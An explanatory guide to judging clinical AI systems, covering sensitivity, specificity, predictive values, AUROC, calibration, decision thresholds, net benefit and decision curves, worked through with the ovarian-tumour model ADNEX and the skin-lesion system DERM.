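# Judging whether a clinical AI system is good enough for its setting

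## What the usual performance figures mean and what one figure hides

A clinical AI system is software that takes patient data, such as test results, a photograph or a written history, and returns something a clinician can act on, such as a risk, a label or a piece of advice. Sellers and news reports usually describe such a system with a single performance figure. Even if the figure is true, a hospital committee may be unable to decide from it, because the system's worth depends on the decision it informs, the patients it will be used on, what it replaces and the consequences of its mistakes. But most of the common figures rest on simple arithmetic, and a reader who can do it can usually work out what an advertised number measures.

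Risk predictors, one of the three main kinds of clinical AI system, estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop it. ADNEX, for example, estimates before surgery how likely a woman's ovarian tumour is to be malignant, which can help surgeons choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its worked example, with data on 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer.

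The second kind reads images or traces, such as skin photographs, scans or heart recordings. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, sorts photographs of skin lesions that staff take with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM goes live in all 18 NHS trusts of South East England from autumn 2026. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the service can discharge the patient without review by a dermatologist.

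Newer assistants built on language models accept pictures as well as text. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) gave images of 200 biopsied skin lesions to two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Choosing from six diagnoses, GPT-6 Astra got 84 lesions right and Claude Fable 5.1 got 85. An image-reading network that Google published in 2015 got 125 right after Lynch fine-tuned it on skin images for about twenty minutes. Neither general-purpose model was in clinical use as a skin cancer assistant.

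### Four outcomes and six measures

In the simplest case, the system either flags a patient as possibly having the condition or does not. Once a biopsy or later follow-up shows who has the condition, every patient falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) has the condition and was flagged. A false negative (FN), or miss, has the condition but was not flagged. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, was flagged but does not have the condition. A true negative (TN) does not have the condition and was not flagged.

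ADNEX produces a probability, so flagging anyone requires a cut-off. Clinical guidance often recommends 10%. At that cut-off, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, 414 with cancer and 164 without. Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had cancer and 296 had a benign tumour. Six common measures can be calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the patients examined who have the condition | (TP + FN) / all | 434 / 894 = 49% |
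| Accuracy | Share of all patients classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 710 / 894 = 79% |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition whom the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have the condition | TP / (TP + FP) | 414 / 578 = 72% |
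| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition | TN / (TN + FN) | 296 / 316 = 94% |

Computer scientists often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". People mix them up because both formulas have the number of ill patients flagged as the numerator, but sensitivity divides it by all ill patients and positive predictive value by all flagged patients. Sensitivity and specificity group patients by whether they are ill, which nobody knows when the flag appears, while the predictive values group them by whether the system flagged them. Van Calster and colleagues consider the predictive values more clinically relevant for that reason, since a doctor with a flagged patient wants to know how likely that patient is to be ill.

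The accuracy of 79% also doesn't show that most of ADNEX's errors were false alarms, 164 of them against 20 misses. Accuracy would have been the same with 20 false alarms and 164 misses, but the results for the women would have been very different.

### One system, two clinics

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags nine in ten patients who have the condition and clears nine in ten of those who don't. Two clinics each run it on 1,000 patients. In the first clinic 20% of patients have the condition, and in the second 2% do.

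| | Clinic with 20% prevalence | Clinic with 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with / without the condition | 200 / 800 | 20 / 980 |
| True positives | 180 | 18 |
| Misses (false negatives) | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 80 | 98 |
| True negatives | 720 | 882 |
| Accuracy | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 16% |
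| Negative predictive value | 720 / 740 = 97.3% | 882 / 884 = 99.8% |
| Accuracy of a system that never flags anyone | 80% | 98% |

In the first clinic, a flagged patient is probably ill. In the second, about five in six flagged patients are healthy, so a clinician who treats the flag as a diagnosis will usually be wrong. The software is identical, but the second clinic has so many more healthy people that the tenth of them flagged by mistake outnumber the sick people flagged correctly, even though nearly all of the sick are flagged.

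Accuracy stays at 90% throughout, and the reason is a small piece of algebra:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

It is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many sick and healthy patients there are. When both are 90%, the weights make no difference. The positive predictive value has prevalence in it in a way that does not cancel:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

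A committee can put its own prevalence into that formula. The result assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the clinic as in the seller's study, which is often untrue.

Finding the right prevalence also takes care. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that appraises health technologies for the NHS, reports that 6% of urgent skin cancer referrals turn out to be skin cancer. Julia Schofield, a consultant dermatologist writing in NHS England's *Exploring the future*, says around 1 in 10 people referred have urgent skin cancer. The 90%/90% system would have a positive predictive value of 36% at the first prevalence and 50% at the second. The two prevalence figures may differ because the sources define a case differently, so a clinic should define the condition before looking up its prevalence.

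### The melanoma app with 99.8%

The system in the last row of the table never flags anyone, yet it often has higher accuracy than the real system. In the clinic with 2% prevalence, it is right about all 980 healthy patients and wrong about the 20 sick ones, so its accuracy is 98%, compared with 90% for the real system.

A news item about DERM shows how easily such a number misleads. The headline of Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) ended with the words "in ruling out cancer". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) open *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a legal and technical study of the EU's AI Act, with a shorter version of this claim, that an app detects melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". They point out that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system which always predicts its absence could score about as well.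 If 2 people in 1,000 have a melanoma, that system classifies the other 998 correctly, so its accuracy is 99.8% even though it misses both people who have the disease.

The 99.8% was probably a negative predictive value rather than an accuracy. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the firm Edge Health, gives the same figure as DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma. Edge Health analysed 33,693 lesions from ten hospital pathways, 2.5% of them melanomas. DERM labelled 776 melanomas correctly and missed 59. It labelled 5,973 other lesions as melanoma and 26,885 as something else. Of the 26,944 lesions that DERM did not label as melanoma, 26,885 were not melanoma, which gives a negative predictive value of 99.8%.

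Accuracy, from the same four counts, is 27,661 / 33,693, or 82%. This system found 93% of the melanomas, yet one that never flagged anyone would have had a higher accuracy, 97.5%.

Edge Health had a good reason to choose the negative predictive value. The NHS wants DERM mainly to send people with harmless lesions home, so what matters most is how often a "not melanoma" label is right. But when a condition is rare, this measure is high even for a test that does no better than chance. Of these lesions, 97.5% were not melanoma, so labelling all of them "not melanoma" would have been right 97.5% of the time. DERM's 99.8% closes about nine tenths of the gap between that baseline and 100%. This is a respectable result, and the comparison is much more informative than 99.8% alone. The invented system with 90% sensitivity and specificity also reaches 99.8% in the clinic with 2% prevalence.

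The figure also depends on what counts as a positive. Edge Health counted only a melanoma label. Of the 59 melanomas counted as missed, DERM had given 19 another suspicious label, such as squamous cell carcinoma, so those would still have gone to a dermatologist, but the other 40 would not. Counting only melanoma labels also understates the false alarms a clinic would see, because every lesion labelled as another cancer or pre-cancer goes for review too. DERM's specificity was 82% for melanoma in this analysis, but between 45% and 73% for any skin cancer in the studies that NICE reviewed.

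Skin Analytics now cites newer monitoring data, which Stanciuc reports as showing that DERM "rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time" and finds about 98% of skin cancers. The 98% figure is a sensitivity. The 99.5% figure sounds like a specificity, but it is presumably another negative predictive value, because the published specificities are so much lower. A buyer should ask for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives to check which it is.

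### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Many systems compute a score first and turn it into a flag afterwards. Two further measures assess the score itself.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the system gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. If two sick patients have predicted risks of 90% and 40%, and three healthy ones have 50%, 20% and 10%, there are six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher predicted risk in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank patients no better than chance, and 1 means every sick patient ranks above every healthy one. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. ADNEX had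 an AUROC of 0.91.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing the five risks above by 100, to 0.9%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1%, leaves it at 5/6. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX. If the model's probabilities were a hundred times smaller, its AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman could have a predicted risk above 1%. At the 10% threshold, the model would no longer flag any of the 578 women it flags now, including the 414 with cancer, and all of them would get the advice now given to women at low risk.

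The example destroys calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the condition. The crudest check divides the observed number of cases by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted risks. For ADNEX, the predicted risks added up to roughly 353 cancers and there were 434, so the ratio was 1.23. Dividing the risks by 100 would raise the ratio to about 123.

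The average predicted risk can be accurate even when high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low. The calibration slope tests for this. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. ADNEX's slope of 0.93 was about right. A calibration plot is better than either number because it compares the observed frequency with the predicted risk over the whole range. ADNEX's curve was almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated the risk of cancer in these patients across nearly the whole range.

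A well-calibrated model can still fail to rank patients by risk. If 20% of a clinic's patients have a condition, a model that gives every patient a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives patients with the condition the same score as those without it.

AUROC has many critics, who mostly object to its use for rare conditions. A system can have a high AUROC and a low positive predictive value, and AUROC does not account for how much worse a miss may be than a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that it can be deceptive when one outcome is extremely rare. Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity.

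Van Calster and colleagues reject this advice, and their defence of AUROC is persuasive. AUROC measures how well a model separates people with the condition from people without it, and it is valid at any prevalence. Prevalence and the consequences of errors are properties of the clinic and the decision, and other measures exist for them. The precision-recall alternative changes with prevalence, leaves out the true negatives and has no simple interpretation. They concede that AUROC is incomplete, since there is no value above which a model becomes "useful". The critics are therefore right about the limits of AUROC, but those limits do not make it misleading.

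### Measures that can prefer the wrong model

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) sorts 32 measures into five groups.

| Group | Measures | What they assess | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | Whether patients with the condition get higher risks | AUROC |
| Calibration | 6 | Whether predicted risks match observed frequencies | Observed/expected ratio, calibration slope |
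| Overall performance | 9 | How close the predictions come to the actual outcomes | Brier score (the average squared error) |
| Classification | 11 | How well a flag at one threshold sorts patients | Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, F1 |
| Clinical utility | 3 | Whether decisions improve once the harms of errors count | Net benefit |

They then check whether each measure is "proper", meaning that a model with the correct probabilities gets, on average, the best possible score. An improper measure can rank a wrong model above the right one. All eleven classification measures are improper at the thresholds doctors normally use. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%, and F1 only at a threshold equal to the prevalence.

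F1, calculated as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is a popular summary measure in machine learning that combines positive predictive value and sensitivity. It ignores true negatives. It was the only one of the 32 measures that also failed the second test, which required a measure either to reflect only statistical performance or to weigh the harms of errors properly.

Accuracy and F1 can both rank the worse of two models higher, as an invented example shows. A hospital acts on any risk above 10%, which implies that it will accept up to nine false alarms to find one case. Of its 200 patients, 100 have a true risk of 15% and 100 have a true risk of 80%. The first model predicts these risks correctly and flags everyone, which gives 95 true positives, 105 false alarms and no misses. The second model wrongly gives the lower-risk group a risk of 5% and flags only the higher-risk group, which gives 80 true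 positives, 20 false alarms and 15 misses. Accuracy is 48% for the first model and 83% for the second, and F1 is 0.64 and 0.82. The second model avoids 85 false alarms but misses 15 patients. If one miss counts as much as nine false alarms, those 15 misses are equivalent to 135 false alarms, so the first model is better by the hospital's own standard.

The same thing happened with real data. Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's underestimated risks with a standard statistical adjustment. The calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal, and every strictly proper measure (one that only the correct probabilities can maximise) improved. Sensitivity and negative predictive value rose, while specificity and positive predictive value fell, as expected when more women cross the 10% threshold. But nearly all the summary classification measures, including accuracy and F1, got markedly worse,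 so a developer who tuned the model for accuracy would have rejected the correction.

For a model that predicts a risk, they recommend that every evaluation report four things:

- the AUROC;
- a calibration plot, with a smoothed curve;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit (true positives minus false positives weighted by their relative harm, per patient examined), over a range of reasonable thresholds;
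- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the condition.

An evaluation can also report sensitivity and specificity, or the two predictive values, as descriptive measures. It should give both figures in a pair, since a system can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every patient.

Three of the four items need a predicted risk, which a system that returns only a label or a sentence does not supply. For such systems, the four counts are the place to start, and a single percentage is especially hard to interpret. In Lynch's test, the language models were right about 42% of the lesions, but a model lost a point for mistaking one skin cancer for another, even though a patient with either cancer needs a dermatologist. Both models also lost only one point for calling an early invasive melanoma on the ear a harmless growth and saying the patient could go home.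 Half of the 200 lesions in the test set were ones that should not be discharged, far more than the 6% of urgent referrals that prove to be cancer, so predictive values calculated from that set would not hold in a referral clinic.

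## Weighing missed cases against false alarms for a named decision

The four counts show how many patients a system misses and how many it flags by mistake, but whether ADNEX's 20 missed cancers and 164 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the women it flags and to the women it doesn't. So before judging a system's errors, a committee needs to know what staff will do differently when the system flags someone.

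### What happens after the flag

In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) give clinicians seven questions to ask about any AI tool, starting with what decision it changes. They don't accept "predicts deterioration" as an answer. They think a useful tool has a definite action attached, such as a bedside reassessment, further tests or a transfer of care.

Suppose 16% of the patients a ward system flags go on to deteriorate, so there are about five false alarms for each real one. If a flag sends a nurse to the bedside for five minutes, five unneeded visits are worth making to catch one patient early. But if a flag moves the patient to intensive care, five needless transfers for each useful one would fill the unit. The predictions are equally good in both cases, so whether they are good enough depends on the action that follows a flag.

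Published models often don't specify the decision they are meant to inform. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a system that predicts which neurocritical care patients will die in hospital. By the standard test of clinical usefulness, explained below, it appeared worth using at every threshold examined. But in the external test, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high-risk survived to discharge, and the researchers had not chosen an action for that group. An extra review by a senior doctor would do the survivors little harm, but withdrawing life support could kill them. The researchers warn against using the high-risk label to limit treatment and want further studies to define an action.

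A milder case is *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, which covers bleeding after tonsil surgery. It tests thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% for "an intervention" and gives two examples, closer surveillance and drugs to stop bleeding. Drugs have side effects that surveillance doesn't, so the same range is unlikely to suit both.

ADNEX informs the choice of operation at specialist cancer centres and helps doctors at other hospitals decide whether to refer a woman to one. Errors have different consequences in each case, so a hospital should state which decision it is using ADNEX for.

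### Deriving the threshold

Once the action is fixed, the next step is to find the risk at which it becomes worth taking. Take a patient whose risk of having the condition is p. If the clinic acts and the patient has the condition, the patient gains some benefit, B, compared with not being treated. If the patient doesn't have it, acting does some harm, H. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. The decision threshold is the risk at which these are equal:

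p × B = (1 − p) × H

p / (1 − p) = H / B

p = H / (H + B)

If acting on a false alarm does as much harm as acting on a true case does good, the threshold probability p is 50%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, p is 10%.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, assign rough values to H and B for ADNEX, using the percentage of women who die or become severely ill. They assume 95% for women whose cancer is missed and 15% for women whose cancer is found and treated, so B is 80 percentage points. For women who have needless surgery for a benign tumour, they assume 5%, from complications such as blood clots or bowel injury. They treat the ultrasound scan as harmless, so H is 5 points. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

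The threshold depends on these inputs, though less than one might expect. Doubling the harm of needless surgery to 10 points raises it to 11%. If instead the benefit of detection is cut from 80 to 45, the threshold rises to 10%.

Few hospitals have good data on harms and benefits, so they usually have to rely on a simpler question. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking a doctor how many patients they would treat or test to find one real case. Their example is a urologist deciding which men should have a prostate biopsy, an unpleasant procedure that causes an infection in around 4% of men. The urologist would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which means a risk threshold of 10%. Some colleagues would biopsy at 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should biopsy below 5%, partly because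 about 5% of all 70-year-olds have high-grade disease and doctors don't routinely biopsy men of that age. The urologist also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%, so the reasonable range for the threshold is 5% to 20%.

For ADNEX, the usual threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each cancer treated. Van Calster and colleagues report that, in discussions, clinicians in several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon accepts up to 19 needless operations per cancer at 5%, and up to three for every two cancers at 40%. Clinicians at the two ends of this range differ almost thirteenfold in how they weigh a needless operation against a missed cancer.

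The "nine needless operations" are a limit for the borderline patient, though people easily mistake them for a forecast. Among women with a risk of exactly 10%, nine in ten have a benign tumour, but most flagged women have a much higher risk. In the 894 women of the previous section, ADNEX raised only about two false alarms for every five cancers it found.

A statistician can't find the threshold by searching the data for the cut-off with the fewest errors. In the ADNEX data from Wynants and colleagues, that cut-off was 31%, where sensitivity was 88%, compared with 97% at 10%. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca*, which reuses the data, reports 2,403 women, 980 of them with cancer. Moving the threshold from 10% to 31% would therefore spare about 213 women a needless operation but miss about 88 more cancers. If missing one cancer is as bad as nine needless operations, those 88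 missed cancers are as bad as 792 needless operations, far more than the 213 spared.

### Net benefit

With a threshold chosen, net benefit puts true and false positives on one scale:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × p / (1 − p)

N is the number of patients, and p / (1 − p) is the harm-to-benefit ratio derived above. Vickers and colleagues compare this weight to a currency exchange rate. An importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars has to convert one currency into the other to work out the profit. Similarly, multiplying by p / (1 − p) converts false alarms into an equivalent number of true positives.

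The misses seem to be absent from the formula, but they lower the first term, because each missed patient is one true positive fewer.

A net benefit means little until it is compared with the net benefits of two policies that need no software: acting on everyone and acting on no one. Acting on no one produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is always 0. Acting on everyone finds every case but treats every healthy patient needlessly.

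The hypothetical system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity produced 180 true positives and 80 false alarms per 1,000 patients in the clinic with 20% prevalence. In the clinic with 2% prevalence, it produced 18 true positives and 98 false alarms. At a 10% threshold, each false alarm counts as one ninth of a true positive, so the system's score in the first clinic is 180 − 80/9, or about 171 per 1,000. Acting on every patient there would score 200 − 800/9, or about 111. The table repeats the calculation for three thresholds.

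| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% prevalence: using the system | 176 | 171 | 160 |
| 20% prevalence: acting on everyone | 158 | 111 | 0 |
| 2% prevalence: using the system | 12.8 | 7.1 | −6.5 |
| 2% prevalence: acting on everyone | −32 | −89 | −225 |
| Either clinic: acting on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first clinic should use the system at all three thresholds if these are its only options. In the second clinic, whether to use it depends on the action. If staff would accept nine needless actions per case, the system is worth about 7 true positives per 1,000 patients. If they would accept only four (a 20% threshold), the score is −6.5, and patients would be better off if the clinic acted on no one. The system's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are 90% in both clinics at every threshold.

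A net benefit of 171 per 1,000 means that the system is worth as much as one that finds 171 cases per 1,000 patients and raises no false alarms. It is not a count of the patients who benefit. The highest possible value is the prevalence, here 200 per 1,000, so a clinic can't compare its net benefit with that of a hospital where the condition is more or less common.

Running the system may also add a burden for every patient, for instance when it needs an extra scan. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues ask how many tests a doctor would do, at most, to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 MRI scans, they subtract 1/30, or 33 per 1,000, from the net benefit. If staff in the clinic with 2% prevalence would do at most 100 tests to find one case, they would subtract 10 per 1,000, and the net benefit at the 10% threshold would fall from 7 to −3 per 1,000.

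### A short rule for a yes/no flag

Committees can often skip the formula. Net benefit is above 0 when TP is greater than FP × p / (1 − p). Multiplying both sides by (1 − p) and rearranging gives

TP / (TP + FP) > p

Acting on the flags is better than acting on no one only if the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is higher than the threshold.

The comparison with acting on everyone works in a similar way. If a clinic drops the system and acts on everyone, it also treats the patients whom the system had left unflagged. It gains the missed cases (FN) and adds needless action on the true negatives (TN). The system is better when the gain is smaller than the added harm, that is, when FN is less than TN × p / (1 − p), which gives

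FN / (FN + TN) < p

The left side is the risk among unflagged patients, or 1 minus the negative predictive value. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, derives both conditions and recommends them as a more intuitive way to explain net benefit to clinicians. They make clinical sense because acting on flagged patients is justified only if their risk is, on the whole, high enough to need the action, and leaving the others alone is justified only if their risk is low enough.

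A yes/no flag is thus better than both simple policies at any threshold between the risk among unflagged patients and the positive predictive value. For the invented system, this range is 2.7% to 69% in the clinic with 20% prevalence, and 0.2% to 15.5% in the clinic with 2% prevalence. The 20% threshold is above the second range, so the system does harm there.

Vickers and colleagues' main example illustrates the lower limit. Of 100 hypothetical men with raised levels of PSA, a blood protein that can indicate prostate cancer, 25 have high-grade disease. A new marker flags 72 of the men and misses 3 of the cancers, so the risk among the 28 unflagged men is 3/28, or 10.7%. Using the marker spares 25 men without high-grade disease a biopsy. For a doctor whose threshold for biopsy is a 10% risk, missing 3 cancers is as bad as doing 27 needless biopsies, so biopsying everyone is slightly better.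 A doctor with a 20% threshold should use the marker.

The rule also helps explain a large difference between ADNEX and an older score, the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), which several national guidelines still recommend. In *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models*, Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025) combined studies that tested both on the same patients. In women who had surgery, RMI at its usual cut-off had a specificity of 92% and a sensitivity of 61%, compared with 77% and 93% for ADNEX. At a 10% threshold, they estimated a 96% chance that ADNEX would be useful in a new centre and a 15% chance that RMI would be, although a buyer worried about false alarms might prefer RMI for its higher specificity.

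If 28% of the women have cancer, the risk among women whom RMI does not flag is about 14%. That is above 10%, so referring everyone would be better than using RMI. Among women whom ADNEX does not flag, the risk is about 3%. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias. Some of the reviewers had also helped to develop ADNEX, although independent colleagues assessed the studies in which those reviewers might have had an interest. A gap this wide probably doesn't depend on these problems.

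RMI gives a score rather than a probability, so it doesn't show users what risk threshold they have adopted. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, a study of 4,905 patients, found that the usual cut-off of 200 corresponds on average to a cancer risk of 45% to 50%. A hospital that refers only women who score above 200 is therefore treating a missed cancer as about as bad as one needless referral, which few gynaecologists would defend if asked directly.

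The rule can also be turned round to find the prevalence at which a given flag is useful. Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, object that a decision analysis usually holds prevalence at the value in the study, although it varies within a hospital as well as between hospitals. They derive a lower and an upper limit, which in the terms used here are

lowest prevalence = (1 − specificity) × p / [(1 − specificity) × p + sensitivity × (1 − p)]

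highest prevalence = specificity × p / [specificity × p + (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − p)]

For the invented system at a 10% threshold, the prevalence limits are 1.2% and 50%. Too many flagged patients are healthy below the lower limit, and too many unflagged patients are ill above the upper one. At a 20% threshold, the limits are 2.7% and 69%. The objection is fair, but the formulas largely resolve it if sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes.

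### Reading a decision curve

A yes/no flag has one set of counts, but a model that predicts a risk has a different set at every threshold, because lowering the threshold flags more patients. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside two reference lines. The line for acting on no one is flat at 0. The line for acting on everyone falls as the threshold rises and crosses 0 where the threshold equals the prevalence.

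Wynants and colleagues published rounded sensitivities and specificities for the 2,403 women in their study, and these are enough to calculate several points on such a curve for ADNEX.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit per 1,000: ADNEX | Net benefit per 1,000: acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 385 | 370 |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 376 | 342 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 350 | 260 |
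| 31% | 88% | 85% | 319 | 142 |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 251 | −184 |

The useful comparison is across a row, between policies at the same threshold. Every policy that flags anyone loses net benefit as the threshold rises, because false alarms count for more, so the decline down the ADNEX column doesn't mean the model is getting worse. ADNEX's lead over acting on everyone grows from 15 per 1,000 at a 6% threshold to 90 at 20%. The model is least helpful to the doctors who most fear missing a cancer, since they would operate on nearly everyone anyway.

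Van Calster and colleagues' published curve comes from the smaller group of 894 women, 49% of whom had cancer. Readers should first settle the range of thresholds, here 5% to 40%, and then see which line is highest within it. ADNEX was above both reference lines throughout. They drew the whole axis from 0 to 100% for teaching, but they advise researchers to show only the reasonable range, because a model's lead at a threshold nobody would use is irrelevant.

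At a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX's net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for acting on everyone. The difference of about 0.014 is equivalent to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra needless surgery or, multiplying by nine, avoiding 130 needless operations per 1,000 with no extra missed cancers. The actual trade-off was that ADNEX spared 296 women advanced surgery and missed 20 cancers.

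Correcting ADNEX's risks, as described in the previous section, cut accuracy to 69% but left net benefit almost unchanged, at 0.444. With one missed cancer counted as equal to nine false alarms, the benefit of finding more cancers was nearly equal to the harm of the extra false alarms.

Other systems can have less favourable curves. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) tests a system that looks for a common valve defect on heart ultrasound. The system's net benefit was above 0 at all the thresholds examined, but below about 23%, acting on everyone was slightly better. If a positive result leads only to a second look by a cardiologist, a sensible threshold is probably well below 23%, and the hospital might as well have the cardiologist look at everyone in a group like this one. The system could be useful if a positive result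 leads to an expensive or risky procedure.

A curve that dips below a reference line often points to poor calibration, as Hoessly explains. A model that overestimates risk pushes healthy patients over the threshold, which lowers the share of flagged patients who are sick. It can then do worse than acting on no one, especially at high thresholds. A model that underestimates risk leaves sick patients unflagged, so it can do worse than acting on everyone, especially at low thresholds. ADNEX underestimated risk in the 894 women, but the risk among those it left unflagged was 6.3%, still below 10%.

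Researchers disagree about whether a decision curve needs margins of error. Hoessly advises showing them, since the observed net benefit varies from sample to sample. Van Calster and colleagues calculate an interval of 0.411 to 0.475 for ADNEX's net benefit at the 10% threshold, but add that such intervals contradict the principles of decision analysis. Their argument has some force, because a hospital that must choose today should take the option with the best expected result, even if its lead is uncertain. But uncertainty matters to a hospital that could wait and collect more data. The ADNEX interval is also a poor guide to how uncertain the model's lead over acting on everyone is, because most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about prevalence, which shifts the net benefit of both options together.

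The more practical uncertainty is whether the result will hold elsewhere. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies and estimated a 95% chance that the version of ADNEX that includes a blood test would be useful at the 10% threshold in a new centre. The estimate was 89% when only studies with a low risk of bias were used.

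### Objections

The threshold is subjective, and some critics say this makes the result subjective too, but avoiding the formula doesn't avoid the judgement. Choosing a system for its accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, which implies a threshold of 50%. Even expert bodies disagree about where to set the threshold. Wynants and colleagues describe how American heart associations lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment in 2013, after which a US government task force set a higher one.

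Clinicians don't have to agree on one risk threshold. If a system has the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range, as ADNEX does from 5% to 40%, cautious and bold surgeons should both use it. If the net benefit lines cross inside the range, as they do for the prostate marker at about 11%, the system suits some patients and doctors but not others.

A hospital could ask some patients before fixing the range of thresholds, because, as Wynants and colleagues note, doctors' valuations tend to differ from patients', which ultimately matter more. Vickers and colleagues argue that researchers don't need to consult patients directly, since a sensible range already allows for people who dislike medical procedures. That seems insufficient, because the range in their example comes from a urologist's guesses about what patients would accept. For an individual decision, the hospital can also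 give the patient the predicted risk instead of a flag, so that a woman with a 12% risk of cancer can apply her own threshold. This works only if the risk is well calibrated and there is time to talk, which an emergency department may not have.

Limited staff time is harder to account for, because net benefit treats each patient separately, as if acting on one never took a place from another. Where waiting lists are long, Wynants and colleagues suggest counting a false alarm as more harmful, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it. This raises H and therefore the threshold. The adjustment is reasonable under moderate pressure, but it can't represent a fixed capacity. A clinic with exactly 20 appointments a week has to limit the number of flags directly. The method also assumes that clinicians act on the flag, and they may not.

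If a tool informs only a few decisions, the hospital can assess it at a separate threshold for each. Barreñada and colleagues' 2024 review suggests that a woman with a cancer risk below 1% may need only follow-up. It also suggests that a woman who does need surgery can have it at a local hospital if her risk is below 10%, but should go to a cancer centre if it is higher. Good results at the 10% threshold don't show that the model is safe for deciding who can avoid surgery.

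In other fields, doctors adjust care gradually as risk rises, and a list of thresholds becomes unwieldy. For such cases, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, propose a single figure, a weighted area under a rescaled net benefit curve. The weights let some thresholds count more than others. They rescale the curve because net benefit is measured in correctly treated patients, and the value of correct treatment varies between interventions. The measure also covers a single treatment for patients whose thresholds differ because they expect different benefits or harms from it. The researchers tried it on two examples in heart disease prevention and offer it as a complement to the decision curve rather than a replacement.

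*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses a cruder version, the area under the whole curve from 0 to 100%, which gives every threshold equal weight. Nearly two thirds of those thresholds lie outside the 5% to 40% range that clinicians consider reasonable for ADNEX, so a model could score best on this measure by doing well at thresholds nobody would use. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also criticise existing area measures. A committee that receives such an area should ask for the curve.

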